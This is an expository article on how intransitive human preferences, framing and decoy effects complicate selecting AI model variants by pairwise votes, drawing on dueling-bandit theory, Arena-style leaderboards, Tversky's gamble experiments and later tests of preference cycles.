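# Intransitive human preferences and winner-stays selection among AI variants

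## Selecting AI variants by pairwise votes: the procedure and its terms

AI developers often choose between two versions of a system or its output, such as two chatbots that differ in their last weeks of training, or two web pages a model wrote for the same request. Much of what makes one better than the other, such as tone or taste, has no agreed scale, so developers show people both outputs and ask which they prefer. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) note in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* that people often find this easier than scoring each output. A variant is any version or output that competes for selection in this way.

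Pairwise preferences need not be transitive. They are transitive if, whenever A is preferred to B and B to C, A is also preferred to C, and intransitive otherwise. Suppose that people compare three variants of a chatbot. A gets 60% of the votes against B, B gets 60% against C, and C gets 60% against A. No ranking of the three agrees with all of these results. This matters more because developers use votes not only to rank variants but also to decide which one survives each round of selection.

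### The selection loop

Selection by pairwise votes runs in a loop of four steps.

1. A developer produces a challenger, or draws one from a pool of existing variants.
2. People compare the challenger with the incumbent, the variant that currently holds the place.
3. A rule turns their votes into a verdict.
4. The loser drops out, and the winner meets the next challenger as the incumbent.

Any procedure that follows these steps with one challenger at a time is winner-stays selection. *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) defines an exact version called Winner Stays. It addresses the "dueling bandit" problem, in which a program must find the best of a fixed set of options from noisy pairwise choices alone. For each option, the program keeps a running count of wins minus losses. After the first vote, the winner has a count of +1 and meets a new challenger with a count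 of 0. The two stay paired until one reaches +2 and the other −1. The incumbent therefore needs one more win than losses to survive, while the challenger must lead by two to replace it. The next challenger must lead by three, and so on. A loser sits out until every option has had its turn, and then a new round begins with the counts carried over. With three options, the first challenger of the fifth round needs a lead of thirteen.

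That verdict rule is a cautious one. A developer could also use a single vote, take the majority of a set number of votes, or keep collecting votes until one variant's share is clearly above 50%. The choice matters because the less popular variant can win by luck. If one variant gets 60% of votes on average, it wins a single vote 60% of the time, a majority of 25 votes about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 votes about 98% of the time.

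The first step also differs between the two settings. Chen and Frazier's options all exist from the start, and those that lose are compared again later, whereas in AI development the challenger is usually new, often a modified copy of the incumbent, and a variant that lost two years ago is seldom tested again.

### The terms, on one example

The win probability of A against B is the chance that A gets the vote in a single judgment between the two. A preference matrix lists the win probabilities for every pair. For the three chatbots it looks like this, with each row showing how one variant fares against the others:

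| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 40% |
| B | 40% | – | 60% |
| C | 60% | 40% | – |

In their survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) say that one option "beats" another if its win probability is above one half, though it can still lose any particular vote. They also assume that these probabilities stay fixed over time and that each vote is independent of the earlier ones. These assumptions make theorems easier to prove, but human voters may not meet them.

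A cycle is a set of three or more variants in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. In the matrix above, A, B and C form a cycle because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Weak stochastic transitivity rules out such cycles, at least when no pair is exactly tied. It requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The example violates this condition because A beats C only 40% of the time. Under strong stochastic transitivity, A's probability of beating C must be at least as high as the larger of the other two win probabilities, which is 60% in the example. Votes can meet the weak condition but not the strong one. If A beat C 55% of the time, the order A, B, C would agree with every majority, but A would win less often against C, the bottom variant, than against B.

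A Condorcet winner is a variant that beats every other variant. The example has none, since each of the three variants loses to another. Chen and Frazier prove their guarantee for winner-stays selection only for sets that contain a Condorcet winner, so it does not cover the example. The guarantee is that the expected number of comparisons that leave out the Condorcet winner stays below a fixed limit, however long the procedure runs. A set without a Condorcet winner has no best variant, in their sense, for the procedure to find.

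The Borda score is a variant's average win probability against all the others. It is defined even when preferences form a cycle. In the example all three variants score 50%, so the score can't rank them. A variant's score also depends on which other variants are included. If a fourth variant, D, loses to A in 90% of votes, to B in 70% and to C in 60%, then A scores 63%, B 57% and C 53%, although A, B and C haven't changed and C still beats A.

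### Where people's votes select AI systems

The best-known public voting site is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, reads two anonymous answers and votes, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site draws new models after every vote, so the winner does not stay on to meet the next challenger. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. This model gives each variant a positive strength, and the probability that one variant beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. AI companies do the selecting, since Arena itself eliminates no variants. They enter several unreleased variants under codenames, and Arena tells voters that their choices can influence "which models move forward". This is choosing the best of a batch by score, which has a similar effect to winner-stays selection but uses a different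 procedure.

Bracket tournaments come closer to winner-stays selection, since winners go on to meet other winners. DesignArena, a site on which people judge AI-made designs, draws four models and gives them the same prompt. DesignArena's *Methodology* describes five battles, each decided by one vote. The first two battles pair the four designs at random. The two winners then meet, as do the two losers. One design now has two wins, one has two losses, and two have one of each. The fifth battle, a tie-breaker, can settle the order of those last two, which ranks the designs from first to fourth. The procedure still differs from winner-stays selection because losers play on and all five votes feed a Bradley–Terry leaderboard.

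Four designs make six pairs, so five battles always leave out at least one pair. This can affect the ranking when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A, B and C from the example are joined by a fourth design, D, that loses to all of them, and the more popular design wins every battle. If the openers are A against B and C against D, then A and C advance, and C beats A for first place. B beats D in the losers' battle, then loses to A again in the tie-breaker. The ranking is C, A, B, D, even though B and C never met and voters would have preferred B. The winner depends on the draw, because A would have come first if D had been paired with A, and B would have come first if D had been paired with B. Contra, which runs a similar contest for image models, uses six battles for four models, as many as there are pairs.

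Live tests on a product's users come closest to strict winner-stays selection. The model in production is the incumbent, and the new build is the challenger that may replace it. In the first half of November 2025, xAI sent part of its traffic to early builds of Grok 4.1 and ran blind pairwise comparisons. Users preferred the new model to the previous one 64.78% of the time. Replacements can be frequent. Willison (2025) reports that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had received five major updates by May 2025.

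Many live tests are A/B tests, in which each user gets only one of the two versions and the company compares how the two groups behave. The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* describes laboratories using such tests to decide which updates to roll out. In a plain A/B test nobody compares two outputs side by side, so the result is a difference between groups, not a win probability. A company may also weigh other evidence before a release, so a live test is strictly winner-stays only if the company always keeps the version that wins the comparison.

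Developers also use pairwise comparisons in preference training. People compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model is trained on their choices to give any output a single score. The developer then trains the AI system to produce outputs that score higher. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the usual assumption, which is again a Bradley–Terry model: the chance that people prefer one output depends only on the difference between the two scores. The developer can repeat the process with new comparisons of the newly trained model's outputs, so that each generation develops from the last. This doesn't require a vote between the old model and the new one.

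### Three sources of a cycle

Cycles occur in votes on AI systems. Gharat and colleagues examined seven sets of human comparisons, covering text, images, video, vision tasks and search. Strong stochastic transitivity failed in all seven and weak stochastic transitivity in four. Every set still had a Condorcet winner, which is mildly reassuring for identifying the top system. Among eight image generators from Arena, one beat each of the others with 60% to 74% of votes, while three of the others formed a cycle with winning vote shares of 52%, 52% and 51%. That cycle is uncertain, because distinguishing 52% from an even split with 95% confidence takes about 2,400 votes on a single pair. In three of the seven sets, the researchers required only one recorded comparison for each pair of models, so some of those violations may be due to chance.

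Chance is one way to get a cycle, and it is easy to confuse with two others.

A noisy judge has a consistent ranking and sometimes misreports it. *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data* (2017), a study of how human various sounds seem to listeners, models intransitive answers as occasional mistakes by listeners who each have a hidden ranking. If a judge ranks A over B over C and gets each pair wrong with probability *e*, independently, the three answers can form a cycle in two ways. Either only the A–C answer is wrong, which has probability *e*(1 − *e*)², or only the other two are wrong, which has probability *e*²(1 − *e*). The sum is *e*(1 − *e*), so a judge who errs one time in five will produce a cycle in 16% of such triples. If the same questions are asked many times, the errors average out and the majority answers follow the ranking.

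When a judge's preferences are truly cyclic, repeating the questions makes the cycle clearer, because the judge has no underlying ranking for the answers to reveal. Such a judge might pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time, no matter how often the questions were repeated.

A group can produce the same figures without a single inconsistent member. Take five people, each of whom has a firm ranking and never makes a mistake:

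- two rank A over B over C;
- one ranks B over C over A;
- one ranks C over A over B;
- one ranks C over B over A.

Three of the five prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, and three prefer C to A, which gives the same preference matrix as the running example. You can't tell from the matrix whether the votes came from these five people or from one judge with circular preferences, and more votes won't help unless somebody records who cast them. Even then, on a site that draws new models after each vote, few people will ever judge all three pairs of the same trio.

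A single judge can also behave like a group. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studies language models rather than people, and explains cycles in a single model's choices as a mixture of several orderings, each consistent in itself. A person who sometimes judges by accuracy and sometimes by charm could produce similar cycles.

### Winning and improving

Suppose the three chatbots go through the loop, with enough votes in each comparison for the more popular one to win. A starts as the incumbent. C beats A with 60% of the votes, B beats C with 60%, and then A, under a new version number, beats B with 60%. After three clear wins in a row by the challenger, the developer is back to the chatbot it started with.

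A long run of won comparisons shows improvement only if two conditions hold. First, the win probabilities must roughly fit a ranking, so that beating the last incumbent is evidence of beating the ones before it. This can fail even when every voter is careful and sincere. Second, the ranking must follow what is good for the user. Votes that contain no cycle can still fail this condition, since flattery or a confident tone might win votes without making an answer more useful.

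## How one person's preferences can form a cycle, and how good the evidence is

A careful person's preferences can form a cycle if they compare options one feature at a time. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky described a rule that has this effect and then looked for people who followed it. Psychologists and economists have argued ever since about whether the people he found really had cyclic preferences.

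### A rule that ignores small differences

Suppose an employer compares job applicants on intelligence and experience. Intelligence matters far more, but test scores are a little unreliable, so the employer treats two applicants as equally bright if their scores differ by three points or less. In that case the more experienced one gets the job. If the gap is larger, the brighter one does. Tversky gave his three applicants scores in multiples of the threshold. With a three-point threshold they could look like this:

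| | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 years |
| Y | 123 | 4 years |
| Z | 126 | 2 years |

X and Y are three points apart in intelligence, which counts as a tie, so the employer picks X, who has more experience. Y beats Z for the same reason. But X and Z are six points apart, so the employer picks Z, who is more intelligent. The employer has applied one rule without error and would make the same three choices if asked again.

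Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means taking the dimensions in order of importance, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. "Semiorder" refers to the threshold below which a difference doesn't count. Someone comparing chatbot answers could easily follow such a rule, choosing the friendlier answer when the difference in accuracy is hard to see and the more accurate one when the difference is too large to overlook.

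### Cycles without ignoring anything

The threshold is not essential. Tversky also described a more general model, the additive difference model, in which a person weighs every difference between two options. Write *u*ᵢ(*x*) for how good option *x* seems on dimension *i*. The person prefers *x* to *y* if

φ₁(*u*₁(*x*) − *u*₁(*y*)) + … + φₙ(*u*ₙ(*x*) − *u*ₙ(*y*)) > 0.

Each φᵢ is an increasing function that gives the weight of a gap on dimension *i*. An advantage and a disadvantage of the same size have equal and opposite weights.

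This can produce a cycle. Suppose that, in Tversky's units, X scores 2 for intelligence and 6 for experience, Y scores 3 and 4, and Z scores 4 and 2. Suppose also that a gap in intelligence counts as its square, and a gap in experience counts as three quarters of its size. Against Y, X loses 1 for intelligence and gains 1.5 for experience, so X wins. Y beats Z by the same margin. But against Z, X loses 4 and gains only 3, so Z wins. The cycle occurs because doubling the gap in intelligence quadruples its weight, while doubling the gap in experience only doubles its weight.

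Tversky proved what conditions the model must meet to rule out cycles. With one dimension, cycles are never possible. With two, the difference functions must be the same apart from a rescaling of the gaps. With three or more, every function must be linear, so that doubling a gap always doubles its weight. If the condition fails, some of the possible options form a cycle, though any particular three may not.

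In the linear case, the sum is the difference between two total scores, one for each option. Anyone who scores each option separately and picks the higher score therefore can't have cyclic preferences. A reward model also scores each option separately, so its scores can't reproduce a cycle even if the human comparisons contain one.

The way options are presented may affect whether people score each one as a whole or compare them feature by feature. Tversky expected people to compare feature by feature more often when they see one dimension at a time, as when political candidates answer the same question in turn. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments that fit this idea. Some participants made cyclic choices, but choices were transitive far more often when the presentation helped people take in each option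 as a whole.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky looked for cycles using five gambles. Gamble *a* paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before it, and its probability of winning was 1/24 higher, down to *e*, which paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. The average payout rose slightly from *a* to *e*, from $1.46 to $1.83. Each gamble appeared on a card with the payoff in figures and the probability as the black part of a disc, so people could easily read a small difference in payoff but miss a small difference in probability. Tversky expected some people to choose the higher payoff when two gambles were close together in the sequence and the better odds when they were far apart.

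Eight of the 18 Harvard undergraduates in a first session showed signs of this pattern, and Tversky invited only those eight back. They came once a week for five weeks and judged each of the ten pairs 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in so they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

These are the results for Subject 1. Each row shows how often that gamble won against the others:

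| | against *a* | against *b* | against *c* | against *d* | against *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | – | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| *b* | 25% | – | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| *c* | 30% | 15% | – | 80% | 60% |
| *d* | 55% | 35% | 20% | – | 85% |
| *e* | 85% | 60% | 40% | 15% | – |

Subject 1 usually chose the gamble with the higher payoff when the two were one or two steps apart, and the one with the better odds when they were three or four steps apart. As a result, *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, *c* beats *d*, *d* beats *e*, and *e* beats *a*. Every gamble beats two others and loses to two, and five of the ten trios form a cycle. The gambles' Borda scores are also close, all between 46% and 54%.

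Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, and by Tversky's test the violation was statistically significant for five of them. All the violations ran in the direction he had predicted, whereas random mistakes should run equally in both directions. But he had chosen these eight from a group of eighteen because they seemed likely to produce cycles, so the six-of-eight rate doesn't measure how common cycles are. Six of eighteen is closer, though he never tested the other ten further.

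This was not obvious to the students. One of them described the pattern almost perfectly, as choosing the higher payoff when the difference in odds is small and the better odds when it is big. But when asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

The cycles also depended on the size of the steps. Tversky tested 36 other students on three sets of gambles. Thirteen showed the cyclic pattern with the original set, six when he widened the steps in probability, and eight when he narrowed the steps in payoff.

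Tversky then repeated the exercise with hypothetical college applicants, described by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He again selected people likely to show cycles, 15 of 36, and fitted the applicants to each person's apparent threshold. About 31% of the trios were cyclic. He calculated an expected rate of 20% for noisy but transitive judges and 30% for judges who followed his threshold rule.

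### The adviser who is never in the same place

Another explanation is that people have a consistent ranking each time they choose, but the ranking can change between choices. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a story in which a doctoral student repeatedly offers his adviser two of three meeting places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). He offers each pair 30 times, and she picks A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times and C over A 20 times.

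She always picks the place closer to where she has just taught. On Mondays she teaches next to A and ranks the places A, B, C. On Wednesdays she teaches next to B and ranks them B, C, A. On Fridays she teaches near C and ranks them C, A, B. Her choices look circular when the three days are combined, and weak stochastic transitivity fails, even though her preferences on any given day are not cyclic. The same thing happened with the five voters whose different rankings formed a cycle.

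Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose a different test, the triangle inequality. If every choice follows some ranking, however often the ranking changes, then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2,

because no single ranking can agree with more than two of the three. The adviser's total is exactly 2. In the same story, a second student's adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. His majorities form a perfectly good order, but his total is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, so no mixture of rankings can explain his choices.

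Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 sets of results that pooled many people's choices. Twelve sets broke the limit, but only four did so by a statistically significant margin, and chance alone could produce about five at the 5% level they used. They concluded that, overall, violations occur no more often than expected by chance. They also pointed out that forcing people to choose hides indifference. Someone who doesn't care which gamble they get will choose each about half the time, and small samples of such choices easily produce majority cycles by accident.

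They rightly gave the pooled results little weight, since some of those studies let people go back and change earlier answers. Data on individuals are more relevant but give a less clear picture. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the same team's tests on three gamble experiments, including Tversky's. For 9% of the participants, the triangle inequality failed with a p-value below 0.02, which chance alone should produce at most 2% of the time. However, some of those participants were selected for the experiments because they had already shown signs of cycles.

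A total above the limit is evidence against a mixture of rankings, but the test can't provide evidence for one. The three chatbots that each win 60% of their votes have a total of 1.8, well under the limit, yet a single judge with truly cyclic preferences could produce the same figures.

### Could errors explain it?

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has objected that breaking the triangle inequality doesn't prove a cycle, because people also make mistakes. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) gives a similar example. A person always prefers X to Y to Z, but errs 5% of the time on X–Y and on Y–Z, and 25% of the time on X–Z. The probabilities of choosing X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X then add up to 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15, which is over the limit. Subject 1's choices among *a*, *c* and *e* have the same total.

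The objection is valid, but it doesn't hold for every pattern of errors. If a person with one fixed ranking errs equally often on every pair, the total stays below 2. It exceeds 2 only if the error rate between their first and last choices is larger than the other two error rates combined. That rate should usually be the smallest, since people make fewer mistakes when one option is much better than the other. Still, two options can be far apart in someone's ranking and hard to compare, and Tversky's *a* and *e* differ widely in both payoff and odds.

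Birnbaum responded by fitting models that allow for both errors and changing preferences. He applied one to an experiment with gambles designed like "nontransitive dice", which beat one another in a circle. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that most participants' choices were consistent with transitivity, but 7 of 22 showed cyclic preferences at least part of the time.

### What response times add

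Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried to determine whether cycles come from errors by looking at how long people take to choose. People generally decide faster and make fewer errors when they have a clear preference. If a cycle comes from errors, at least one of its choices should be slow.

They tested this on two existing sets of data. In one, by Davis-Stober and colleagues, 60 people judged 20 pairs of gambles, 48 times each. In the other, by Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people judged ten pairs, 20 times each, while lying in a brain scanner. For each participant, the economists counted a pair as fast if the average response time was below that person's median. They then counted violations of weak stochastic transitivity along every possible loop of gambles:

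| | Davis-Stober data | Kalenscher data |
|---|---|---|
| Loops with a violation | 21% | 15% |
| Share of violations made up of fast choices only | 54% | 90% |

This is suggestive, but a pair can also be quick to judge for reasons that have nothing to do with preference, such as an easy display. The 2024 version of *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* therefore relies on a stricter test, which compares choices within the same pair. Take all of a person's choices between *x* and *y*. Let *X*(*t*) be the share in which the person picks *x* within time *t*, and *Y*(*t*) the share in which the person picks *y* within that time. The data establish a preference for *x* if

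*X*(*t*) ≥ *Y*(*t*)

for every *t*, with a strict inequality for at least one. In other words, pick any deadline and count only the choices made before it: *x* must never be behind. If the condition holds for every pair around a loop, the economists count the cycle as genuine.

For example, one of Kalenscher's participants chose in a cycle among three gambles, preferring each to the next in 55%, 80% and 60% of choices. Another did so with 65%, 90% and 60%. Both cycles violate weak stochastic transitivity. The second participant's three preferences all passed the timing test, but one of the first participant's failed, so the first cycle might be noise.

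The test also gives the right result for the adviser, if she decides faster when one place is much closer than the other. She picks B over A only on Wednesdays, when she is right beside B and A is the farthest of the three. Those should be her quickest choices between the two, so by a short enough deadline she has chosen B more often than A, although she chooses A more often overall. The condition therefore fails, and her apparent cycle doesn't count. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues work through a mathematical version of the same case.

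Among the loops where the test could establish every preference, an average of 19% per person were genuine cycles in the Davis-Stober data and 14% in the Kalenscher data. Individual rates in the Kalenscher data ranged from 0% to 50%. The test confirmed 19% of all violations of weak stochastic transitivity in the Davis-Stober data and 40% in the Kalenscher data. The rest could be noise or real cycles, so the economists treat the confirmed cases as a lower bound.

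They consider it proved that cyclic preferences exist. That conclusion depends on the assumption that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. The assumption would fail for someone who impulsively picks the larger dollar amount but chooses differently when taking more time, because the fast choices would be the mistaken ones. If the assumption holds, the test accounts for both changing rankings and random errors, which the triangle inequality alone can't do.

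### Which model fits best

Another approach is to test whether a model that produces cycles describes people better than transitive models do. Ranyard and colleagues did this for Tversky's gamble experiment and four replications, with 116 people in total. Their main model simplifies Tversky's additive difference model. The strength of preference for the gamble with the higher payoff is a linear function, *a*₀ + *a*₁*d*, where *d* is the number of steps between the two gambles. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve, then converts this strength into the probability of choosing that gamble.

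For Subject 1, the best-fitting line is 2.52 − 0.98*d*. It crosses zero between two and three steps, where the preference flips. The line's two parameters describe all ten pairs fairly well. The model predicts that the subject chooses the higher payoff 82% of the time at one step (75–85% observed), 64% at two (60–70% observed), 40% at three (40–45% observed) and 20% at four (15% observed).

The researchers compared this straight-line model with one closer to Tversky's original rule, in which the strength of preference stays constant up to a threshold and then jumps to another value. In likelihood tests, the straight-line model, with parameters that produce cycles, best described about 20% of all participants, while the threshold model best described under 2%. People whose preferences cycle therefore seem to weigh payoffs and odds against each other rather than ignore small differences altogether.

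Subject 1 also shows why experts could disagree for so long about the same data. The conventional test of the triangle inequality gives a p-value of 0.34, so chance could easily account for a total of 2.15 with only 20 choices per pair. But a Bayesian comparison, which also takes into account how many other results each model would allow, favors a model with no restrictions on the choices over the triangle inequality by ten to one. It favors the straight-line model over the unrestricted one by about 1,400 to one. The Bayesian analysis supports a cyclic model for six of Tversky's eight participants, and for three of those six, that model also breaks the triangle inequality.

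The most persuasive result is that, in four of the five experiments, Ranyard and colleagues could use one set of a person's choices to predict whether that person would produce cycles in another set. The Bayesian analysis supported a cyclic model for 20 of the 29 people they expected to produce cycles, but for only 5 of the 31 they did not. If the cycles were random errors, one set of choices would not predict them in the other.

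### How common cycles are, and which options produce them

Across all five experiments, the Bayesian analysis by Ranyard and colleagues supported a model that violates weak stochastic transitivity for 35% of participants and a model that violates the triangle inequality for 23%. The conventional tests gave nearly 30% and 16%. These shares include 26 people whom the original researchers dropped after a first session and about whom little is known. The rate also varies between experiments. In the replication by Regenwetter's team, the analysis strongly supported a model that violates the triangle inequality for only one participant in 18.

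It seems that a substantial minority of people have cyclic preferences among options designed to produce cycles, while most people rank even those options consistently. Cycles could be much less common among other options.

The options that produce cycles form a chain of small trade-offs. In the Davis-Stober data, the ten loops with the highest rates of confirmed cycles all came from the set of gambles where neighboring payoffs differed by $1.27, rather than the set where they differed by $3.13 or more. The steps in probability were the same in both sets. In the most frequent cycle, people twice gave up $1.27 for an extra 1/24 chance of winning, then undid both trades at once by giving up a 2/24 chance for an extra $2.54. The response times established all three preferences in 48 cases, and in 28 of those the preferences formed this cycle.

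In the Kalenscher data, a common cycle ran the other way. People accepted slightly worse odds for $25 more, three times in a row, and then gave up the whole $75 to get the original odds back. So it is hard to predict which feature people will favor in the small comparisons. In both cases, people judge several small steps differently from one large step of the same total size.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simple gambles with two numerical features. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues list other studies that found intransitive choices among sums of money paid at different dates, and among sound systems, flights and software packages. The evidence is weaker for hypothetical medical treatments and for sexual partners. A chatbot's answer has many more features than a gamble, few of them numerical, so the rates above can't be applied to AI variants. The structure of the cycle may carry over better,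 since a challenger is often a slightly modified copy of the incumbent. Someone with Subject 1's preferences would approve each small step from *e* back to *a*, then choose *e* over *a* 85% of the time.

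## How wording, layout and the other options change a judgment

The students in Tversky's experiment produced preference cycles even though he presented every pair in the same way. Changing the presentation can also change people's judgments. Framing is a change in how the same two options are presented, such as a new question, order or layout. Menu dependence means that people's preference between two options depends on which other options are present.

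A true cycle remains when the frame is fixed and people choose between only two options at a time. These effects are not cycles, though in practice they can produce votes that look the same. Someone who answers two questions differently may have a consistent ranking for each question. Someone who prefers A to B only when C is also on offer may still rank all three consistently when choosing between two at a time.

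### How a change of frame can look like a cycle

Suppose that most voters find A more useful than B, and B more useful than C. If the question is which answer they would rather read, the majority order is C, A, B. Under either question, each variant gets 60% of the votes against any variant below it. A developer starts with A as the incumbent and rewords the question after the first round:

| Round | Question | Incumbent | Challenger | Winner |
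|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which would you rather read? | A | C | C, with 60% |
| 2 | Which is more useful? | C | B | B, with 60% |
| 3 | Which is more useful? | B | A | A, with 60% |

These are the same results as in the running example, but the majorities form no cycle under either question. The developer could find this out by repeating the first round with the second question, because A would then beat C.

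*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites work by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in which simple changes to wording or display shifted the preferences people gave for training AI systems.

### What a third option does to a choice between two

The best-known case of menu dependence is the attraction effect. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, film and television sets. Each option had two features. One set of beers looked like this:

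| | Price of a six-pack | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The target is cheaper than the competitor but not as good. The decoy costs as much as the target and is worse, so there is no reason to buy it. Students almost never chose a decoy, but adding one still helped the target. In one case, a decoy raised a car's share of choices from 44% to 66%. The target's share rose in 18 of 24 cases, and the average gain across all 24 was 9.2 percentage points.

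This violates a condition called regularity, under which a new option can take votes from the existing ones but can't increase their share. Decoys that were worse than the target on its weaker feature, like the beer above, raised the target's share by about 13 points, while those that were worse only on its stronger feature raised it by about 4.

An option can also gain share by being in the middle. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, called this the compromise effect and tested it on 372 students. In one choice, students saw a $299 television with a picture rating of 80, a $350 one with a rating of 85, and a third set that varied. The $299 television got 48% of choices when the third was a poor set for $146, which made it the middle option, but 23% when the third was an excellent set for $503, which made it the cheapest. Across five product categories, an option's share was 17.5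 points higher on average when it was the compromise, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of 11 cases.

Simonson proposes that people who are unsure what they want look for a choice they can defend. A decoy gives them a reason to choose the target, and the middle option seems safe. Consistent with this, he also found that the attraction effect was stronger among students who expected the class to evaluate their choices. But the compromise effect was not reliably stronger in that group, so his explanation is only partly confirmed.

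### Where these effects fail

Most of these experiments describe every option with numbers, and the attraction effect seems to depend on that. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies in which people could taste or see at least one feature, or learn about it without numbers. None showed an attraction effect. In one, people sampled cherry and grape Kool-Aid. Adding a watered-down grape drink lowered the regular grape's share from 53% to 39%, whereas an attraction effect would have raised it.

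Frederick and colleagues then presented the same options with and without numbers. A decoy doubled the target's share from 14% to 28% when they gave the odds of a gamble in figures, but raised it only from 24% to 26% when they drew the odds as the shaded part of a wheel. With television sets, a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when a rating showed the picture quality, but not when a photograph did. The effect also disappeared when they took materials from an earlier study that had found it and removed the quality ratings, leaving only verbal descriptions. Of these tests, the last is the closest to a choice between two pieces of text.

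Numbers may matter because people can read them as amounts. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* distinguishes visual features that people perceive as magnitudes, such as a bottle's volume, from those they don't, such as its color. Devine et al. (2025) also found the attraction effect outside the laboratory. In a very large set of consumer purchases, British wine buyers favored bottles that were clearly better than others available, though frequent shoppers were less susceptible.

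The size of the effects also depends on how they are measured. *Where are the context effects?* pools 23 papers with 29,538 observations. Adding a new option reliably changed how often people chose one original option over the other, but the attraction and compromise effects only weakly raised an option's share of all choices. The evidence that people favor middle options is stronger. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) covers 142 experimental results and finds that people chose middle options significantly more often than others, though the strength of the effect varied widely with the method.

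People comparing chatbot answers usually read prose without ratings, so a decoy answer would probably influence them little. Automated judges may be more susceptible to decoys when their inputs contain numbers. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) had two older models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) choose between job candidates described by years of experience or by degrees. Adding a slightly worse copy of one candidate made both models more likely to pick the original.

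### Side by side or one at a time

Preferences can reverse even when no third option is involved. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 for the torn dictionary and $19 for the intact one. People who saw only one offered $20 for the torn dictionary and $24 for the intact one.

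Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. When people see two dictionaries side by side, they can judge the number of entries by comparison, and it then outweighs the torn cover.

People voting on AI variants see two answers together, while users normally see one. An answer that cites twelve sources may beat one that cites eight, even though a user who saw only the second might never have thought eight was too few. An A/B test, in which each user sees only one variant, can therefore favor a different variant than a side-by-side vote does, without either group making a mistake.

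In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) compared choosing between two answers with scoring each one separately, using language models as judges. They took the answer a judge had rejected, rewrote it in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, and asked the judge again. The judges reversed their preference in about 35% of cases when choosing between two answers, and in about 9% when scoring each answer separately from 1 to 7. The four judges were open models from the Llama and Qwen families, so neither figure can be used as an estimate for people.

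The lower rate does not prove that separate scores are better, since a coarse scale can hide real differences. But a second test suggests that the paired format makes judges look for a winner. The researchers built pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well, and asked the judges to consider only how well each answer followed them. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them.

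### When only two variants are on the screen

Winner-stays selection shows voters two variants at a time, so no third variant on the screen can act as a decoy or make another look like the compromise. Voters may still remember other options.

Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, tested whether the options people have already seen affect their later choices, using personal computers that differed in memory and price. Half the participants first chose within three pairs in which extra memory was expensive, and the other half within three pairs in which it was cheap. Everyone then chose within the same two pairs, where the price of extra memory was in between. Of those who had seen expensive memory, 52% picked the computers with more memory, compared with 18% of those who had seen cheap memory.

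Earlier offers also affected choices between gifts that combined cash with book or music coupons. After seeing gifts in which each extra coupon meant $5 less cash, 73% chose the gifts with more cash, against 47% after seeing gifts in which each extra coupon meant $15 less. Learning about prices doesn't explain this result. Buyers can reasonably learn from earlier offers what computer memory ought to cost, but people can't learn from other gifts how much they value a coupon. In further tests with computers and tires, a single earlier comparison had about as large an effect as three.

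An option can affect people's choices even when they can't choose it. In one of Simonson's tests, students chose between two calculator batteries while a third was listed as unavailable. One battery lasted 12 hours and had a 2% risk of corrosion. It got 66% of choices when the unavailable battery made it the middle option and 40% when it did not.

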